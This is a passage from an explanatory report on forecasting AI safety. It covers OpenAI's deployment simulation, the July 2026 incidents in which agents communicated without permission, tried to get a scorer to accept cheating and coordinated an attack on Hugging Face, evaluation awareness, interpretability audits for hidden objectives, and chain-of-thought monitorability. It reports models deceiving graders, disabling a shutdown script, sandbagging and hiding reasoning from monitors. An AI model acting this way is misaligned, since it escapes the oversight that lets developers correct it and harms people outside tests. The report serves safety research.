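OpenAI deals with part of this problem by testing new models on real requests. It says its researchers take recent conversations, remove the old model's reply and have the new model write another. They count how often the new model misbehaves to forecast how often it will do so after release, and they look for kinds of misbehaviour that no existing test covers. After the release they check the forecast by making the same count on real traffic.

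OpenAI researchers tested this method on four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at any usage data, a direct test of foresight that most work on predictability lacks. The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that the average error with recent conversations was a factor of 1.75. With an error of that size, a forecast of 40 bad replies per 100,000 would mean a true number of about 23 or 70. That is accurate enough to decide whether a problem needs fixing before release.

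The comparison with simpler methods is less impressive than it looks. OpenAI's paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* examines kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation was closer to the new model's actual rate than the previous model's rate was in 8 of 11 cases, and closer than a set of deliberately difficult prompts in all 4 cases where OpenAI could compare them. If the simulation and the previous model's rate were equally likely to be closer, the simulation would be closer in at least 8 of 11 cases about 11 percent of the time. The selection also favours the simulation, because it includes only cases where the previous model's rate was wrong by a factor of at least 1.5.

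Replaying a conversation is harder for coding agents because their commands change files, so the old results no longer apply. OpenAI had to simulate the tools' responses as well. The Daily Pac reports that a check meant to tell simulated sessions from real ones ended up at 49.5 percent, where guessing would give 50. But each simulation starts from something people did with an older model. If users give the new model longer jobs or more freedom, the old conversations will not include those uses.

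Outside evaluators cannot easily repeat the work because, as OpenAI acknowledges, they generally have no access to private conversations. OpenAI's researchers also tried forecasting from 100,000 conversations in WildChat, which outsiders could use instead, but the errors were larger. For now, a developer can therefore predict its own model's behaviour better than a regulator can.

### The incidents of July 2026

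The month after OpenAI published this work, about 1,200 of its agents communicated without permission during a cybersecurity test, and agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had put the agents in separate computing environments, which should have prevented them from cooperating. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agents had spent days trying to get the test's scorer to accept cheating.

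Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident a "major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Cotra was surprised despite having forecast AI risk for years.

On July 28, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems during a routine cybersecurity test. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI found 19 instances of unsanctioned action by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, some directed at real people and organisations. AISI knew of no real-world harm.

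The conditions were unusual. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI tests models with open internet access and some safety filters turned off to find out what they can do. It had also set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution. The testers had assumed that models with alignment training would not need explicit instructions against deceiving people. Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying that the agents took actions "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate".

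METR's June evaluation found that GPT-5.6 Sol often broke the rules of a test to get a better score, and a month later the model broke rules in AISI's test. METR's result gave reason to expect more rule-breaking from Sol, but the cheating rate could not show that agents would act against people outside the test. Forecasters seem better at predicting which kinds of misbehaviour will continue than how serious they will become.

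### Evaluation awareness

A model may recognise a test because the task is unusually tidy, the names are obviously invented, or the situation seems designed to tempt it. If it then behaves more carefully than usual, the test understates the risk. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of cases it takes to be real and 0.1 percent of those it takes to be tests, and it recognises 90 percent of tests:

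measured rate = 0.10 × 2 percent + 0.90 × 0.1 percent = 0.29 percent

The true rate in use is about seven times higher. If the next model behaved the same way in use but recognised 99 percent of tests, the measured rate would fall to 0.12 percent, and the developer would wrongly report that misbehaviour had more than halved.

Tests can also overstate risk, because a model that treats a test scenario as unreal may take risks it would avoid in real use. Counting how often models mention being tested does not reliably show how often they recognise a test, because they can do so without writing it down.

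Evaluation awareness could therefore make pre-release tests less informative as models improve, even while the tests get better. OpenAI's simulations are the best available response. OpenAI found that models showed signs of suspecting they were being tested about as often in simulated conversations as in real use, and far more often in traditional tests. The simulations work because they use requests from real users. The same realism will be harder to achieve for dangerous situations that have never occurred, because testers have to invent them.

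### From incidents to rates

An incident proves that a model can behave in a certain way under certain conditions, but not how often it will. Estimating that requires knowing how many times the behaviour could have occurred. AISI's 19 instances would suggest a common behaviour if there were 50 runs, but a rare one if there were 50,000. The number of agents at OpenAI doesn't solve this problem, because the 1,200 were in contact with one another. If hundreds of agents copy one agent's idea, the result is closer to one observation than to hundreds.

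Replaying an incident many times would produce a rate, but only for conditions that researchers chose because something had already gone wrong in them. To estimate how often the behaviour will occur in ordinary use, one also needs to know how common those conditions are:

rate in use = share of jobs with the dangerous conditions × rate of misbehaviour in those conditions

If an agent misbehaves in 30 percent of replays and similar conditions arise in one job in 100,000, it will misbehave in three jobs per million. A company running ten million jobs a day would have 30 cases daily. Replays can measure how often the agent misbehaves under those conditions, but estimating how often the conditions arise requires records of real use, which developers hold. That frequency will rise if customers give agents more access and longer tasks.

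The number of recorded incidents also depends on how closely organisations monitor their systems. AISI discovered its incident because its security team monitors data leaving its systems, and a company without such monitoring might have missed it. A rise in reported incidents by 2028 could therefore come from worse model behaviour, wider use or better detection.

METR wants independent investigators to establish why an incident happened as well as what happened. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions such as whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and AISI took nearly three months to publish its examination of why Mythos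 5 pursued an unsanctioned attack. A developer may release its next model before an investigation ends, but knowing the cause would still let it check later models for the same fault before release.

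## Experiments on model internals: how much can be explained

An investigator looking for the cause of an incident can examine a model's internal computations as well as its behaviour. Researchers can now recognise many of the concepts a model uses, trace parts of a calculation from prompt to answer, and occasionally find an objective that someone has hidden in a model. But they can explain only a small part of what happens inside a large model, even when it gives a one-word answer.

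### More concepts than neurons

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Between layers, the model's state at that token is a long list of numbers, which researchers call activations. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, each of which combines these numbers into a single number. Many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things, which makes it hard to follow the computation by labeling each neuron with one concept. For example, one neuron in an image model was active for both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

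A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, superposition: a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 1 | 0 |
| Tax | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Opera | −0.5 | −0.87 |

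To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies the two neurons' values by that concept's row and adds the results. When the text is about snow, the check gives 1 for snow and −0.5 for the other two, and the network can ignore negative results. When the text is about snow and tax, the neurons' values are 0.5 and 0.87, and both checks give about 0.5, which is weaker but usable. If all three concepts occur together, their values cancel out, so this works only when few concepts are present at once. But a researcher who looks only at neuron 1 and sees −0.5 can't tell whether the text is about tax or opera.

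Cammarata, of Goodfire, disputed this explanation in October 2026, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition. Based on preliminary audits of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job and another 7 percent have two related jobs, counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable in an older model, by the project's most generous measure. Cammarata thinks many neurons look like mixtures because they come to respond to related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

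The 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one job and on how much weak activity the researcher ignores, and Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons and found that neurons were predictable and could be described concisely. Goodfire has a lot to gain from this conclusion. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has discussed buying the company or working with it, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Other groups should repeat the audits before anyone relies on the 90 percent figure. Even with a correct label for every neuron, researchers would still have to work out how thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer.

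### Probes: testing for a known concept

The simplest tool, a probe, avoids the problem of single neurons by using all the activations at once:

score = (w₁ × a₁) + (w₂ × a₂) + … + (wₙ × aₙ) + b

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations. A researcher collects examples with and without some concept, and an algorithm adjusts the weights w and the constant b until a positive score means the concept is present.

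In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well probes detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples, some of which used tricks to get past the model's safeguards. Others contained a harmful request but asked for something innocent, such as its word count. They tested the probes on 3,850 examples from other collections, with new tricks and new innocent tasks. The probes were nearly perfect on both sets.

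A probe takes very little computation to run because it needs only one multiplication per activation, but someone must already know what to look for and have examples of it. A probe can also pick up an accidental difference between the examples. In the Google data, the harmful and harmless prompts at first differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and the team had to remove these differences. A probe may also detect information in the activations that has no effect on the answer.

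Researchers can test for an effect by steering, which means adding a concept's direction to the activations or subtracting it. Nanda describes how, when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests unexpectedly dropped to zero. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8 percent, which showed that the model's recognition of the tests had hidden some of its misbehaviour.

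### Sparse autoencoders: looking for unknown concepts

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that looks for concepts without labelled examples. It has a long list of features, each with its own direction in the activations. For each set of activations, it gives most features a strength of zero and a few a positive strength. It then adds up the directions of the active features, in proportion to their strengths, to rebuild the original activations. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

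loss = Σ(aⱼ − âⱼ)² + λ × Σfᵢ

The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between each original activation aⱼ and its rebuilt value âⱼ. The second part is a penalty based on the sum of all the feature strengths fᵢ, which discourages the network from using many features at once. The researcher chooses λ to set the balance between the two. Suppose using one more feature at a strength of 0.5 would reduce the error from 0.30 to 0.22. If λ is 0.1, the added penalty is 0.05 and the total loss falls to 0.27, so training favours the extra feature. If λ is 0.2, the added penalty is 0.10 and the total rises to 0.32, so training leaves it out. Designs differ in how they calculate the penalty.

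A person or another model then reads the passages where a feature activates most strongly and labels the feature. Researchers hoped these features would be the model's real concepts, separated from superposition.

Smith and colleagues used their harmful-request test to check this. The best single feature could not separate even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than an ordinary probe on the new examples. Retraining the autoencoder on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe that used the rebuilt activations also did worse than one that used the originals, so the autoencoder had probably lost some relevant information. The comparison was slightly unfair to sparse autoencoders, because the team had used them to find the formatting differences that might have misled the ordinary probes. But other groups had got similarly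 poor results when using these features to probe models, steer them or remove knowledge from them, and Google DeepMind gave the method lower priority.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a more basic problem. They made artificial data from features they had chosen themselves, so they knew the right answers. They measured the quality of the reconstruction by the share of variance explained:

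share explained = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average)

Three of the four leading autoencoder designs explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong parts. Real models may differ from the artificial data, but nobody can run the same check on them because their true features are unknown.

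Sparse autoencoders are still useful for suggesting what to investigate. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that the autoencoders may be less effective for working with known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. Anthropic used autoencoders this way on Claude Mythos Preview. Examples in *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that work, include features labelled "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "security bypass". An active feature of this kind gives an investigator a reason to look more closely, but it does not establish a motive, since the same feature might be active when the model summarises a spy novel.

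### Tracing one answer from start to finish

A list of active features does not show how one leads to another. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic developed attribution graphs to do this for a single output token:

1. They train a network called a transcoder, which imitates what the model's neurons do, whereas a sparse autoencoder copies the activations. Its loss also combines an error with a penalty for using many features.
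2. They run the prompt and add corrections wherever the imitation differs from the model, so that the two match exactly on that prompt. Nobody can interpret these corrections.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying the first feature's strength by the weight of the connection between them.
4. They remove the features and connections that matter least. This typically cuts the number of items in the graph tenfold and loses about 20 percent of the behaviour explained.
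5. They group features with related meanings by hand.
6. They change those features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas.

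In the graph, the word "Dallas" activates features for Dallas, which activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates features for capitals, which activate others that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the name-a-capital features together activate features that promote the word "Austin", and the model writes it. Another path leads directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses both memory and two-step reasoning.

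The team then tested the graph by changing the features inside the model.

| Change inside the model | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress the Dallas features | The capitals of other states |
| Suppress the name-a-capital features | Words that are not capitals |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | Sacramento |

The last change is the most convincing, and it is strong evidence that the Texas step helps to cause the answer. The prompt still mentions Dallas, but replacing the supposed middle step changes the answer to the one the new step would produce.

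Lindsey and colleagues judged that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from these successes. Even in those cases, they had captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their method also treated attention, the part of the model that moves information between tokens, as fixed. The graph could show that information about Dallas had moved to the end of the sentence, but not why. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added an account of why attention moves information.

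Researchers outside Anthropic have used the method too. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce a set of replications and extensions by people at five organisations, including Google DeepMind and Goodfire. But each graph explains only one token, so a 500-token answer would need 500 graphs. Each graph may have hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections even after the unimportant ones are removed.

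### Turning activations into sentences

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method for explaining a model's activations in ordinary language. The method starts with three copies of the model. The first supplies a set of activations. The second writes a description of them, up to about 500 tokens long. The third tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the second copy for descriptions that lead to a small reconstruction error. For Claude models, the descriptions explain 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

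The loss does not require a description to be true or even readable, so the team first trained the copies on ordinary summaries to give them a readable starting style. They also checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the plain meaning.

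The descriptions helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. The team suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. Anthropic could correct a fault like that in the training data itself.

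In another test, the team rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different number. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this, showing that the earlier answer influenced the final one more than the tool's result did. Researchers can read the descriptions quickly to form a hypothesis, then test it with the slower attribution method.

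This second step is necessary because the descriptions often contain false statements. For a passage about Korean history, one description included a historical source that was not in the passage. Statements about the general theme were true more often than specific details, and statements that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. A reader can check a claim about the prompt against the prompt itself, but has no similar way to check a claim about what the model was planning.

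The method has also given a new estimate of evaluation awareness. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions showed signs of it in 16 percent of runs of a coding test for destructive behaviour, although the model never mentioned being tested. The rate was 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified and less than 1 percent in real conversations. It generally fell when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, as would be expected if they were measuring evaluation awareness. They warn against reading the percentages literally, since they counted a run if any of 50 randomly chosen tokens showed a sign. On a blackmail test, this method found less awareness than the model's own written statements did. The figures are better for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model recognises one.

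### Audits with a hidden objective

An audit game gives researchers a known right answer, which they usually lack. In the Anthropic exercise that Amodei described, one team hid an objective in a model, and three of the four teams that looked for it found it. The fourth had no access to the model's parameters or training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with an AI agent as the auditor. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. These biases included higher scores for recipes with chocolate and lower scores for advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so. The auditor, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the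 model and use various tools. It succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases.

Auditors without access to the training data succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts when they could use the new descriptions, and in less than 3 percent when they could not, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the test. They had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected those habits.

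In one version, the cheapest method, searching the training data, did best. When the auditor could search only the early training documents, it often searched for "reward model" and found the fictitious study almost at once. Adding the new descriptions did not help. The auditor was less successful with access to all the training data, because it assumed that the problem came from later training and searched mainly there. An auditor with the right records may therefore not need interpretability methods, but a real flaw may not have left such an obvious document.

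If each audit independently had a 14 percent chance of finding the objective, at least one of ten would find it 78 percent of the time. Someone would still have to recognise the correct report, and the audits might all miss for the same reason. For example, the result depended on which layer the researchers examined. Descriptions from about halfway through the model mentioned reward-model bias, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only the individual habits.

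Real audits before release are harder in one respect, since nobody knows whether there is anything to find. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the team examined a training task in which the model had used a macro, a kind of programming shortcut, after being told not to, and had added a line to its program saying it had used none. The descriptions suggested that the model was trying to mislead the grader. The behaviour already looked suspicious, and the descriptions helped to explain it. A dangerous tendency that has not yet affected behaviour is much harder to find.

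### Why progress is hard to measure

Because nobody has a list of the true concepts in a real model, researchers have often used reconstruction error to compare methods. Nanda regrets using it this way. His team spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity, without knowing how small the error had to be for a sparse autoencoder to be useful. The team learned much more later by trying practical tasks.

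The newer method has the same difficulty. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, the descriptions of Opus 4.6 explained less variance throughout training than those of two smaller Claude models, yet did best on four of five tests of whether they contained useful information. This shows that a better reconstruction score on one model need not mean a better explanation than on another. It doesn't prove that larger models are easier to explain, because the models and training budgets differed. The share of false statements in the descriptions also stayed about the same while reconstruction improved.

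Intervention is a stricter test, and plausible explanations sometimes fail it. When Opus 4.6 wrote a rhyming couplet about a rabbit, the descriptions suggested that it had planned the word "rabbit" before starting the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and steered the model towards the edited version. This succeeded only about half the time. When they directly replaced the activations with ones rebuilt from the edited description, the behaviour did not change. This failure alone does not show whether the description was wrong or the plan was stored in another layer or across several tokens.

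A successful intervention can be ambiguous too, since pushing a model towards "mouse" might make it write "mouse" in any sentence. For a better test, the team asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They then changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and steered the model to match. This produced odd answers more often than a push in a random direction did, although the edit mentioned no odd number. This is good evidence that the description had captured something the model was using. However, the original behaviour was fragile and apparently did not recur in the version customers use.

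When Lindsey and colleagues changed features to test their attribution graphs, their method guaranteed that certain effects inside the model would match the graph. They therefore gave more weight to changes in the model's output, where the method did not guarantee a match.

### What could speed up or slow down the work

AI can take over much of the work of interpretation. A person may need hours to make sense of a graph with hundreds of features, while a cheap model can label thousands of them overnight. Tigges and colleagues already use agents to describe neurons, and Anthropic's auditor ran without a person directing each step. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes an attempt to group the features in a graph automatically. On two simple examples about capitals, it averaged 0.53 out of 1 on a measure of how much of the path from prompt to answer runs through features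 rather than uninterpretable corrections. The approach still has to be extended to much larger graphs.

Falling prices will help less with reading activations. A copy of the model under study writes the natural language descriptions, so they cost about as much per token as that model does. Describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million tokens of output, which would cost $100 at Claude Opus 5.5's list price of $20 per million. If developers build larger frontier models, the cost of reading them will rise, even while the price of a fixed level of performance falls. Cheap models can still label features, grade descriptions and search for patterns, because those jobs don't require a copy of the latest model.

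Training describers is affordable for a small model. For the open-weight Gemma 3 27B, the main training stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours, which would cost about $1,350 at the March 2026 rent of $2.35 per chip-hour. But the share of variance explained rises roughly with the logarithm of training time, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the training time by the same factor. Developers may save some money by reusing one set of describers, which seem to keep working after the model is trained further.

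New designs could make models either harder or easier to explain. Attribution graphs had to be extended to cover attention, and a design that works very differently may need new tools. But Cammarata found that improvements to an old image model, made only to help it learn, raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer from almost none to at least 99 percent. Cammarata reports similar results for ordinary and mixture-of-experts language models with up to trillions of parameters. If these results hold up, researchers could study neurons directly instead of training a second network for every model.

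The largest change so far is in researchers' goals. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding models' mechanisms. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as investigating incidents and detecting misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier. Lindsey explains that models are getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, and that recent incidents have created a need for people who can establish their causes.

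Critics of Google DeepMind's change argued that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that a team which insists on quick results may never make them. Nanda accepts that this might be true and wants some researchers to continue the more ambitious work, but he thinks the field already has too many people doing what they find most interesting. He also recommends trying simple methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script in a test, his team read its reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once they stated clearly that shutdown took priority, the model complied every time, so they did not need to examine its activations.

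### What this supports for 2028 to 2033

Unlike prices or time horizons, interpretability has no long series of comparable measurements. The figure of a quarter of prompts comes from one model in 2025, and the 12 to 15 percent success rate comes from one audit game in 2026. The figures of 1.7 and 90 percent of neurons come from different models and were measured by different standards. A forecaster cannot calculate a yearly rate of progress from these numbers, so only broad forecasts are justified.

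By the end of 2028, leading developers will very probably use several of these tools routinely to test and investigate new models. Anthropic already does, and the two best-known teams are working towards this. The tools will probably be most dependable for problems that people can define in advance and illustrate with examples, because probes need little compute and already work well on some such problems. The tools should also become better at suggesting causes of strange behaviour, which researchers can then confirm in the training data or by experiment.

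The evidence does not support a forecast that developers will be able to certify a model free of hidden objectives by 2028. Anthropic's automated auditor failed to find the one objective planted in a model in at least 85 percent of attempts, even with full access to the model's activations. Human teams with more information have done better, so this result is not the limit of what interpretability can do, but it is far from the reliable detection of most problems that Amodei set as a target for 2027. This could change by 2033, especially if Cammarata is right about neurons and AI agents take over most of the analysis.

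A complete explanation of an ordinary answer is also unlikely by 2028, and changed priorities at Anthropic and Google DeepMind make it less likely by 2033. A bank that must explain why it rejected a loan applicant should not plan on getting the reason from a large model's activations. It could make the decision with a simpler model and use the language model to draft the letter.

Developers could make later forecasts much better by repeating the same audit every year on a fixed set of models, some with planted flaws and others without any, so that auditors' false alarms can be counted. If the success rate at finding the flaws rose from 14 percent to 40 percent and then 70 percent, with few false alarms, forecasters would finally have a trend to extrapolate.

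## Tests of written reasoning: does it show how a model decides

Examining a model's activations takes special tools and access to its parameters, but anyone who reads English can follow most written reasoning. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (2025), Tomek Korbak of OpenAI called this lucky and said that ten years earlier, researchers had expected agents to reason in long lists of numbers, which would have left people with only the agents' behaviour to judge them by. Korbak said the text is informative because current models have to write out their steps to solve difficult problems, and because they struggle to leave things out even when told to. Measurements from the autumn of 2026 suggest that both claims are becoming less true.

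### What the text has revealed

A model's written reasoning can reveal a motive that its actions leave unclear. OpenAI describes tests in which a model should refuse dangerous instructions. A model may work out that someone is testing its alignment but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience, and so obey. Someone who sees only its actions can't tell this mistake from ignoring the danger, though the two faults would need different corrections.

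OpenAI calls reasoning about grading, rewards or monitoring "metagaming". By the end of one stage of training, this reasoning had become so elaborate in some scenarios that researchers found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) stresses that the company measures only the metagaming that a model writes down.

Written reasoning could also expose a model that was trying to influence its own training. For example, a model might write that a certain answer will make later versions keep a goal it believes its developers want. That goal may be harmless, but a model could use the same reasoning to protect a bad one, and someone who saw only the answers would not notice either attempt.

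One model can check another's written reasoning for misbehavior. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to read the reasoning of o3-mini, a stronger model, and catch it exploiting flaws in how coding tasks were scored. They found that this can work far better than monitoring only actions and outputs. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, much of what researchers know about models deliberately doing badly on tests also comes from the models' written reasoning.

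### Hints that go unmentioned

Reading a model's written reasoning helps explain its behaviour only if the text reflects what determined that behaviour. Anthropic's 2025 hint experiment is the best-known test of this. The researchers asked a model a question, then asked it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model switched to C, the hint had probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in about 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

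Suppose 200 answers switch to the hinted option and the reasoning mentions the hint for 50 of them, a rate of 25 percent. Some of these answers would have switched without the hint, because models vary from run to run. If about 30 answers also switch to each of the other wrong options, roughly 30 of the 200 probably switched by chance, and the rate is closer to 50 ÷ 170, or 29 percent. The correction is small here but can be large when a hint has little influence.

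Both models date from early 2025, so these percentages are out of date. Some other results from that time were worse. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, although that study used only one kind of hint and one exam.

The hint experiment proves that written reasoning can omit a decisive cause of the model's answer. It is weaker evidence about difficult tasks, because a model can use a hint without any reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a shortcut from question to answer that bypasses the written text.

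### Reasoning that a model cannot do without

Several researchers argue that when a model needs to write out its reasoning to solve a problem, the writing shows how it reached the answer. Similarly, a person can say what 7 times 8 is without writing anything down, but most people need paper to multiply two five-digit numbers, and the paper then shows how they did it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. It also cites a study of "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer.

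Experimenters can test whether a model needs its written reasoning by changing or removing the text. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four such tests, all from a 2023 study at Anthropic.

| What the experimenter does | What happens if the answer depends on the meaning of the text |
|---|---|
| Asks for the answer without any reasoning | The answer often changes |
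| Inserts a mistake into the reasoning | The answer often changes |
| Rewords the reasoning | The answer stays the same |
| Replaces the reasoning with meaningless tokens | The answer often changes |

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models relied heavily on their written reasoning for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others. On most tasks, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning. That fits the argument about necessity, since a better model can do more without writing out its reasoning.

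Researchers have since shifted their focus from faithfulness to a more practical property called monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Written reasoning can help with this even if it is not a complete account of the model's computation.

Written reasoning can also be honest and still mislead a monitor. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), models were instructed to stay faithful to a source document. In 65 percent of its reasoning texts on one group of sources, a Claude Sonnet model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. A monitor that had not seen the original instruction would find nothing wrong with such reasoning. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without mentioning it. Both models are older,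 but monitors of newer models also need to see the instructions along with the reasoning.

OpenAI's December 2025 study *Monitoring Monitorability* tested the argument about necessity more widely, comparing models, lengths of reasoning and stages of training. Most of the models were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. Longer reasoning generally made a model's behaviour easier to detect, and reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did little to make it harder. A smaller model could match a larger one by reasoning for longer, which made it easier to monitor but more expensive to run.

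### The measurements of late 2026

GPT-6 Astra, released nine months later, is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to write down incriminating information, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI measures monitorability by recall, the share of misbehaviour that a monitor catches. One version of the monitor reads only the prompt and the reasoning, another reads the prompt and the actions, and a third reads everything.

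Astra writes less than Sol, which gives a monitor less to read, but this can explain only part of why Astra is harder to monitor. According to the system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the monitor that sees everything did significantly worse with Astra "across most output token lengths". *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, treats the shorter output as the main difference.

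AISI measured how much models can do without writing by giving them mathematics problems and allowing no written working. It rated difficulty by how long a student who is good at competition mathematics would need. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says Astra solved problems that would take the student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested before solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

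The jump may be smaller than it looks. When Astra came out, AISI estimated about 30 minutes but warned that the figure might be inflated because the model could have seen some of the problems in training. Minutes spent on mathematics also don't convert into minutes of office work. Still, if the result is even roughly right, an ordinary judgement such as which of two job applicants to interview is probably well within what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning.

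Long jobs are different because the best models now complete tasks that take a person many hours, far beyond 40 minutes of mental arithmetic. OpenAI found that when Astra needed to reason in writing to solve a problem, the reasoning appeared recognisably in the text. This supports the argument about necessity, but a reader of a long text may still miss what matters. An agent that writes 20,000 tokens while comparing suppliers may need all that text to work out the prices, yet choose between two similar bids for a reason it never writes down.

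Korbak's other reason, that models struggle to leave things out, has weakened as well. In March 2026 OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented this limitation as reassuring. Six months later, OpenAI compared how often models followed instructions about their reasoning in texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Instructions followed (percent) |
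|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9 |

AISI also found that recent models are better at omitting specified content, though they still have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. Its tests explicitly instructed models to omit the content, and it has no figures on how often they do this in ordinary use.

### Is capability alone to blame?

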